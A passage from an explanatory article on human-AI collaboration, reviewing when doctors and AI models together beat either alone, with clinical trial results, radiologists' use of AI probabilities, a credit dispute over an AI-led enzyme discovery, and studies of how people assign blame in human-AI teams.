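At an accuracy of 50%, this gives a threshold of 0.5. At 80%, it gives 3.2, which rules nothing out because a correlation can't exceed 1. But the paper explains the theorem by saying that two parties who are each right 80% of the time need an error correlation below 0.8. That number comes from setting the threshold equal to the accuracy, a shortcut that works only when both parties do little better than guessing. A footnote in the paper restricts the formula to that situation, but most experts and AI systems worth consulting do much better than guessing.

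The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on the formula. At a correlation of 0.63, the doctor and the model can still achieve synergy, but they must settle at least 73% of their few disagreements correctly. Whether they can do so depends on what information they have about each other's mistakes.

Guo and colleagues also tested 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. A computer chose between the two answers using each party's confidence. Pairings below the estimated threshold beat the better party by 4.2 percentage points on average, while the rest gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. Because the threshold is in doubt, it is safer to conclude only that pairs gained more when they shared fewer errors. The pairs that beat the better party did so through a fixed rule, without any conversation.

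### What happened when clinicians overruled the AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove a general version of the overruling condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). If the AI is stronger and the pair always keeps an answer they agree on, the pair beats the AI alone exactly when the person is right more often than wrong when she overrules it. If the person is stronger, she must instead be right more often than wrong when she gives way to the AI.

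The researchers then examined seven datasets from earlier studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. Some studies used a real AI system and others a simulated one. The last two columns below are based on the researchers' counts of right and wrong answers and, like their analysis, treat each diagnosis as a choice between two options.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Disagreements in which clinicians kept their own answer | How often they were right to keep it |
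|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the colon | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |

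The person and the AI together beat the better of the two only in the last three rows. In the first four, the AI was stronger, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. They improved on their own first answers but would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI may discourage people from correcting it. In the four failures, however, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, which suggests that they overrode the AI often, but in the wrong cases. Encouraging them to challenge it more would probably have made things worse unless they also learned when it was likely to fail.

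The table can't show that better judgement about disagreements was the only reason some pairs succeeded and others failed. In all three successes, clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, which matches the 2024 finding that pairs do better when the person is stronger. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and all four failures involved a simulated AI.

### Can a conversation produce a better answer than either started with?

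The arithmetic so far covers cases where the doctor and the model each have a finished answer and must choose between them. In cyborg-style work, they can also develop an answer together, as when the model's question reminded the doctor of the tooth. Ferrario and colleagues allow that a pair choosing among several diagnoses may settle on one that neither proposed at first.

The 97% in the example is therefore a limit on choosing, and a conversation could in principle exceed it. It could also talk both parties out of a correct answer. The full calculation has four parts:

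gain over the AI = cases where the person rightly overrules it − cases where she wrongly overrules it + cases where both began wrong and ended right − cases where both began right and ended wrong

In the example with independent errors, the person and the AI both start out wrong in only 3% of cases, so discussion can add at most 3 percentage points by correcting those cases. Both start out right in 68%. If discussion turned one in twenty of those right answers wrong, the pair would lose 3.4 points, more than the most it could gain. With shared errors, the possible gain is 12 points. A conversation that produces new answers is therefore most valuable when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, which is also when choosing between their first answers helps least.

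In the three clinical datasets with synergy, the final decision was right 307 times after the clinician and the AI had both first answered wrongly, compared with nine times in the other four datasets. For ulcerative colitis, these corrections, minus the cases where both were right at first but the final decision was wrong, account for just over half of the pair's advantage over the clinicians alone. For spinal X-rays, the clinicians corrected ten shared errors but changed 16 shared correct answers to wrong ones, so they would have done better to keep every answer on which they and the AI agreed.

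These numbers can't show that the AI helped produce the better answers. The clinicians saw each case twice, and some might have noticed their mistake on a second look without any AI. They also received the AI's assessment and then decided on their own, which is much less interaction than the doctor's twenty-minute exchange. To isolate the benefit of conversation, researchers would need to record both parties' first answers, then randomly assign some experts to discuss the case with the AI and others to reconsider it alone for the same amount of time. They could then check whether conversation corrects more of the cases both parties first got wrong than a second look does, and how often it leads to a wrong answer in cases both first got right.

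AutoAnalysis does not separate out such cases either, but its results limit how optimistic one can be about them. When an experiment let people converse with a generative model, the final scores included any new answers that came out of the conversation. Yet across the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two. If conversation often leads to excellent new answers, those gains have not been large enough to offset the losses elsewhere. The gains might still be large for particular kinds of work, and 54 experiments are too few to rule that out.

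### Does a reliable pair have to beat both?

Ferrario and colleagues ask what synergy, which they call complementarity, is good for, given how hard it is to achieve. They list four problems with using it as the standard for joint work. It has little theory behind it. Researchers can measure it only after they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe today. It leaves out other concerns, such as whether errors fall mostly on one group of patients. And any gain counts as a success, no matter how small it is or how many resources it takes.

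They propose treating it as evidence that a way of working is reliable. Their argument draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis herself, but she may have good reason to accept it if this doctor, using this model in this way, has usually been right. A record of beating both the doctor alone and the model alone would strengthen that reason, because it suggests that the two catch each other's mistakes.

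On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a model never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, yet a doctor who passed on its answers would be perfectly reliable. A doctor who is right 50% of the time and a model that is right 55% of the time might reach 60% together, which would be synergy but still too unreliable for patients to depend on.

This defence is sensible, and it bears on the inseparability claim. Since the patient's confidence rests on the whole process, she can be justified in accepting a diagnosis without knowing whether the doctor or the model was responsible for it. The defence's weakness is that the process keeps changing. If the hospital updates the model, or the doctor becomes less careful, last year's record may no longer apply. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask for monitoring and fresh checks after updates, so someone has to keep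 measuring how the doctor, the model and the pair perform.

They also suggest subtracting the cost of working together:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

Here λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement that an organisation requires for each unit of cost. In the example where the doctor overruled the model 60 times, the pair avoided ten errors per 1,000 cases. If she had to spend ten extra minutes on each of the 290 disagreements to find those 60, the work would take about 48 hours, or nearly five hours for each error avoided. A hospital might gladly spend that time to catch a deadly infection but not to correct a minor billing code.

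Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Clarice, a forensic examiner who compares voices in recorded robbery calls with suspects' voices. Under the conditions her software has been validated for, her conclusions usually match the software's, and working together improves accuracy only slightly. Every extra round of comparison takes time, and she must document it well enough to defend it in court. If her laboratory pursued this small gain, it could delay investigations and hearings.

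## What do trials with doctors show?

The clinicians in those seven datasets received an AI system's answer and then made their own decisions. Since late 2023, researchers have also run randomised trials of doctors working with language models. In some of these trials they also scored the model on its own, which lets them test for synergy as well as augmentation.

### Why did GPT-4 score higher without the doctors?

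*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 American doctors, 24 of them still in training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer, so the scores measure reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

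Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The 92% probably overstates the model's ability. It comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the researchers had refined their prompt beforehand, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Clinicians had also gathered and summarised the facts of each case. Someone had to hear the murmur in the feverish patient from the first section, for example, before any model could take it into account.

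Still, the doctors could use the same model and gained little from it. They may have prompted it badly, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Goh and colleagues proposed such explanations but did not test them.

A later trial with a much stronger model gives some support to the last one. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, doctors with AI 57.5% and GPT-5 alone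 77.1%.

These doctors saw GPT-5's diagnosis on the screen without having to write a prompt. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of those answers (48%) and stayed wrong in the other 93, which Bentegeac and colleagues call "a failure of uptake".

Wrong suggestions from GPT-5 seemed to do little harm. The researchers report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the AI group gave about 69 correct first answers in total, so that figure probably includes cases in which GPT-5 was also right. If so, the risk of being misled by a wrong suggestion was higher than one in 69.

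The 20-point gain in this trial is strong evidence of augmentation, although the trial compared doctors using GPT-5 with doctors who had nothing to consult. Goh and colleagues instead compared GPT-4 with Google and UpToDate. Neither trial found synergy, which agrees with the average result across many fields. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

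### How should a radiologist use an AI's probability?

Doctors who ignore good advice would do better to follow it more often, and radiology offers a precise way to study how much more, because many AI systems for reading scans report a probability. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested how professional radiologists used such probabilities. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the experiment involved 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones. But showing the radiologists the AI's probability did not improve their accuracy on average.

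To see what they should have done, suppose that 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 30%. The AI then reports a probability of its own. Bayesian updating, the same rule for revising odds that applied when GPT-4 defended its recommendations to consultants, requires:

new odds = her odds × (chance of this AI report if the patient has pneumonia / chance of this AI report if not)

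The doctor must work out both chances given what she has already seen on the X-ray. If the AI reports 30% because it detected the same shadow, its report adds no new information, so the fraction is one and she should stay at 30%.

If the AI's evidence is entirely separate from hers, the fraction equals the AI's odds divided by the odds for patients like this in general. With an AI report of 1%, the fraction would be (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11. Her odds would fall from 3/7 to 3/77, a probability of about 4%.

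Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The table applies these errors to the example, with "half weight" meaning the square root of the fraction.

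| AI's report | What the AI detected | Correct new estimate | If she treats the report as separate evidence | If she also gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Only the shadow she saw | 30% | 62% | 46% |
| 1% | Something she could not see | 4% | 4% | 11% |

In the first row, she counts one shadow twice and becomes far too worried. In the second, she adjusts too little but still ends up closer to the truth than she was at 30%. The actual results followed the same pattern. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident, particularly that a patient did not have the disease, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The gains and losses averaged out to no improvement.

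The first row also suggests a problem with simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more. Giving the report half weight limits the effect of double counting, so the result is 46% instead of 62%. A radiologist who learned to give the report full weight but still treated it as separate evidence would do better when the AI was confident and worse when it was repeating what she already knew.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect. But the cause can differ. In a separate experiment, Moehring and his co-authors found that fact-checkers underused the AI mainly because they overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists assessed their own readings roughly correctly but underrated the AI.

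Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their errors, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of those colleagues, has proposed that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. He and Eric Topol also argued for clearly separate roles in an editorial publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

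This recommendation against having the radiologist and the AI work on the same case is the most direct challenge to cyborg-style work from medicine, but it has limits. The same experiment found that radiologists became more accurate when they received contextual information about the patient, which the AI did not have. A high-confidence AI reading of an image can be wrong if the patient's history would have changed it. As another remedy, Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on what radiologists tend to overlook, so that the two have less information in common.

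The radiologists also had only a number and couldn't ask what it was based on. They would have needed to know that to avoid counting the same shadow twice. Doctors can ask a language model for its reasons, although its account of them may be wrong.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to design a better way for doctors and a language model to work together. They instructed GPT-4 to give its own assessment of a case, compare it with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Seventy American doctors used this system in a trial with the same six cases and scoring scheme as the trial by Goh and colleagues.

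The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In one, 27 doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, pasted the case and their answer into the system, read its reply, and then kept or revised their answer.

Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026). That is a reason to run a larger trial, but not enough to establish which order is better.

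| Trial | Model | Who speaks first | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | The doctor decides when and what to ask | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | AI | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | Doctor | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Doctor | 37% | 58% | 77% |

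The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians, and those for Everett and colleagues are averages. The last row shows only how often the right diagnosis was in the top three, so its percentages can't be compared with the others. In every row, doctors with AI scored lower than the AI alone, though the gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues was small enough to be due to chance.

The 75% in the table comes from the first answers of doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, according to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Everett and colleagues had no separate group without AI, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes whatever those doctors would have gained from a second look at the case. The comparison between 75% and 85% is cleaner because it involves two randomly assigned groups.

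Doctors who know that an AI will check their work may also try less hard at first. In the kidney trial, the AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw AI. The groups may have differed by chance, but less effort is a plausible explanation. If doctors did try less hard, comparing their answers before and after they see the AI overstates how much the AI helps. Everett and colleagues' trial shows no sign of this, since its baseline of 75% was almost the same as the 74% in the earlier trial.

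The order did affect how independent the two opinions were. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, and they later examined 29 cases from each group. When the model had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, all three appeared in the list it was meant to produce independently in 48% of cases. When it had not seen them, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case in only 3% of cases.

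So a doctor who gives the AI her assessment first may get her own ideas back and mistake them for confirmation. This is the same double counting as the radiologists', except that here the AI's opinion repeats the doctor's because hers was part of its input. Having the AI answer first avoids this, but its answer could influence the doctor before she has formed a view. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the doctor write down her assessment while the model analyses the case in a separate session, and only then showing each the other's answer. That would also leave a record of both initial assessments.

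### Has conversation been shown to help?

None of these trials randomly chose which doctors could reply to the AI's answer, so they don't isolate the effect of the back-and-forth that cyborg-style work depends on.

The nearest evidence is mixed. Goh and colleagues let doctors converse freely with GPT-4 and found no clear benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial that used GPT-4 in the same way for decisions about managing patients, such as what to do once a diagnosis is likely. In that trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Conversation with a model can therefore accompany better decisions,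 but the doctors might have gained as much from reading one good answer or spending two more minutes on the case.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors could talk freely with the system after reading its assessment. Of the 43 doctors who answered before seeing the assessment, 14 never talked with the system, but all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its analysis. A larger share of the AI-first group talked with it (24 of 27), and that group had the higher average. Talking may not explain the difference, because doctors chose for themselves whether to do it.

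Everett and colleagues credit their system's collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial. That may be right, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. But the doctors also differed in their experience with AI. In the earlier trial, 5 of the 25 doctors given GPT-4 had never used a language model, while only 6 of the 70 doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial had never used generative AI. The system also failed to show its comparison of the two opinions, a feature meant to help the doctors, in 10% of the cases where the doctor had answered first.

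The largest gain in the table came from the kidney trial, where doctors could not converse with GPT-5. But fixed advice does not always work. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, doctors who saw a model's standard output scored 5.0 points higher than those with no advice, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance.

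Information the model has can also get lost in conversation. In a study with members of the public, chatbots often mentioned the relevant condition at some point, but users did not always notice or remember it, one of the researchers writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Doctors should be better at recognising the important sentence in a long reply, but the kidney specialists often failed to adopt a correct diagnosis even when the reply was short.

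Present evidence indicates that AI advice can help doctors diagnose written cases, but nobody has shown that conversing with the AI adds to the benefit. The doctor whose model reminded her of the pulled tooth gained something from the exchange that a fixed answer might not have given her. It is still unknown whether such moments are common enough to outweigh the time conversation takes and the mistakes it brings.

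### Do patients do better?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is somewhat closer to practice than studies of written cases, because doctors had to find the relevant facts themselves. They had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. Since the patients were simulated, the trial couldn't measure whether the assistant affected patients' health.

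The best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi and Kiambu. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to review a clinician's notes as she writes them. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark offers advice she can choose to read, and a red alert stays on the screen until she acknowledges it. She makes every decision. She does not converse with the model, except by adding to the record, so this is closer to an automatic second opinion than to cyborg-style work.

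Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda followed up by phone, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

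A later trial of the same tool used patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

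After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result changed direction, with 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped somewhat or not at all. With fewer than 200 failures in total, the trial could have detected only a fairly large effect.

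Clinicians' notes improved much more clearly than patients' health did. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But a tool that comments on notes will tend to produce better notes, and the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions such as the correct use of antibiotics or the treatment of high blood pressure. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, is therefore being generous when it describes the result as better clinical decision-making. The fall in errors that Korom and colleagues reported was also based on notes, so it may partly reflect better record-keeping.

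Clinicians often did not follow the tool's advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. Some clinicians may have known things about a patient that were missing from the record. But as in the kidney trial, clinicians often had good advice and did not use it, which may be one reason patients did not clearly benefit.

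Individual patients may still have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have missed it. But she heard the sound through her own stethoscope, so the tool must have helped by getting her to listen, or to take what she heard seriously. A trial can estimate how often such help changes what happens to patients, but it can't establish what Njeri would have done that day without it.

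Evidence from American-style hospital care is weaker because it comes from a gradual rollout, not a randomised trial. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement would rise in either case, so the rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

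## Can anyone tell who made the decision, and whom do they blame?

A hospital that knows only how often its radiologists agree with an AI can't tell who is making the decisions. Other observers have similar trouble. A client sees only the finished product, a manager may see a log of how employees used the software, and the expert has her own memory.

### What can a reader find in the product?

Readers are poor at spotting text written by AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people did little better than guessing, particularly if they seldom used AI. People also tend to overrate their ability to spot it, especially when they believe AI writing has an obvious style.

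Detection software might do better, because it can measure patterns in word choice that a reader would miss. But even a perfect detector of AI wording could misidentify who decided. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, one participant took the idea of "resilient infrastructure" from a chatbot, as a way to prepare for extreme weather, and explained it in her own sentence. Another had his own idea for dividing up a group essay and had the chatbot write the sentence. The detector would label the first sentence as human and the second as AI, although the first idea came from the chatbot and the second from the participant.

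The consultants with the brand case could have fooled it in the same way. Some centaurs did the analysis themselves and had GPT-4 improve their prose, so their memos would look machine-written. A self-automator who reworded GPT-4's recommendation would appear to have made the decision herself.

A percentage wouldn't help much either. If software estimated that a memo was 40% AI-written, GPT-4 might have written two paragraphs out of five or lightly reworded all of them, and in both cases a reader still wouldn't know who chose the brand.

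### Why do usage logs mislead managers?

Candelon and colleagues warn about companies that track only edits and acceptances. Such a company would log one accepted memo and no edits for two consultants who worked very differently. The first pastes the brand case into GPT-4 and accepts the memo it returns. The second disputes a sales figure, points to a remark in the interview notes, asks for the best case for another brand, and accepts the tenth draft. She never edits the text herself because she tells the model what to change.

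Such a log could even rank people in the wrong order, because a consultant who accepts the first recommendation and then corrects the punctuation makes more edits than one who argues with the AI for ten rounds.

Counting prompts would separate these two consultants, but it could mislead in other cases. Ten prompts might be ten requests for a shorter memo, and a single prompt might follow an hour of careful analysis on paper. Time could mislead too, because a consultant who waits 15 minutes before accepting an answer may be checking it or doing something else. A manager who reads the whole exchange can rule out some of these explanations, but she can't see what the consultant thought between prompts or why the consultant finally agreed.

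Zindulka and colleagues got a log that showed where each piece of text came from, but only by restricting how people worked. When participants were supposed to work alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. When they were supposed to use the chatbot, they had to copy its text and could change it only by deleting words. A company could not impose these rules and still have cyborg-style work.

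### Do people remember which ideas were theirs?

The 184 participants in this experiment came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

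| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 38% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% |

These percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. With only two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time. The 38% in the second row is worse than guessing. It means participants claimed about six in ten of the AI-assisted ideas as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. Conversely, they credited AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence.

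The test displayed the sentences but not the original ideas, so participants may have worked out who wrote each sentence and assumed that the idea came from the same source. This would fit all four rows, because the assumption gives the right answer only when the idea and the sentence share a source. If participants relied on it, the 79% in the last row overstates how well they remembered.

Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

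In one way, it was easier to tell whose idea was whose in the experiment than in cyborg-style work, because each step had a clear source. The doctor who remembered the pulled tooth after the model's question would find it much harder to say whether the diagnosis was her idea. But she would probably remember a real patient better than a participant remembers 40 short ideas about plastic waste and phishing emails. Some participants may also have steered the chatbot towards an idea and so felt, with some reason, that it was theirs.

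Even so, an expert's sincere account of who contributed what deserves limited trust a week after the work. Courts and scientific journals sometimes ask for such accounts much later than that. Months after submitting a court filing, a lawyer may have to say which parts came from AI, and an honest answer could easily credit the AI with too much or too little.

### Who discovered the enzymes?

A dispute about credit began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in large viruses that infect bacteria and includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for the enzyme sits next to a row of repeated DNA sequences, somewhat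 like the repeats that led scientists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own, picked out 3,500 candidates in 21 hours, and the search narrowed these to a shortlist of 20. One agent then noticed the repeats. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite the session transcripts as evidence that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The report has six authors, all human.

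Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had not published its findings. He had also used Claude regularly for about the last three years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his research.

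Anthropic denied this. It said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre has good evidence that he knew about the enzymes first. He has the patent filing, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been talking with Mestre about them for years. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only that Claude recognised the repeats beside it. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats too, more than a year before the announcement.

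The evidence that Claude's search depended on Mestre's work is weak. He finds the overlap striking, partly because both groups used data from the same 2022 experiment to study the repeats. But anyone could have used that data, and if the repeats are in the viruses' DNA, an independent search would find the same ones. The overlap would then be about as likely without copying as with it, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A mistake that appeared in both Mestre's drafts and Claude's analysis would be much stronger evidence of copying. Mestre also doubts that the agents could have found such rare sequences so quickly, though the size of the search may explain their speed. He accepts that "coincidences happen", and NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

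The transcripts can't settle this. They record what Claude did during the search, but not what its training had made it likely to notice. An independent investigator would need to search the training data for Mestre's drafts.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how much Anthropic's biologists contributed. The biologists chose the family of enzymes and gave Claude five examples, but The Irish Times notes that they did not describe their precise prompts. They would have contributed much more if they had mentioned unusual neighbouring DNA than if they had asked for anything interesting.

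Mestre's own research seems closer to cyborg-style work than Anthropic's search does. He used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and said he had "completely switched" his way of doing science. If Claude deserves some credit for Anthropic's finding, it may deserve some for his as well. It would be unwise to rely on his memory of which ideas were his to settle that question, given the experiment on memory.

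### Whom do people blame when they don't know who was at fault?

People assign responsibility even when they have no information about who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a team that processed loans at a bank, made up of either two people or a person and an AI. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't indicate which member had made it.

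Participants then rated how responsible one human member was on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that person, and in others they judged somebody else. The researchers randomly chose whether the other member was a colleague or an AI system.

| Study and mistake | Person judged | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
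| 1: Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: Falsified client finances | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2: Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3: Loans that clients could not afford | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference in standard deviations, like the Hedges' g in the meta-analyses. (For the falsified finances, the paper also gives 65.6 in its overview, but 64.6 fits its other statistics.)

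In every comparison, the person got more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The differences were moderate, between 7 and 13 points. In the last three studies, where the slider divided responsibility between the two members, the AI still received between 35% and 44% of it.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. In their account, people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, participants rated the human as having more autonomy when the partner was an AI, and this accounted statistically for about 44% of the shift. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it. Two rival explanations had less support. Participants who imagined an AI partner felt no greater threat to their self-worth,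 and how much of a mind they saw in the AI did not explain the difference.

The researchers go too far in also claiming that the effect overcomes people's tendency to protect themselves from blame. In the fourth study, people with an AI partner gave themselves 55.6 but gave "Jo", a fictional employee in the same position, 64.1, so they were still easier on themselves. They also had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility for an imaginary mistake. A loan officer whose job was at risk might be much quicker to blame the software. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which would have publicly committed them to their analyses in advance, but the effect went in the same direction six times, so a fluke is unlikely.

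### What changes when people know who chose what?

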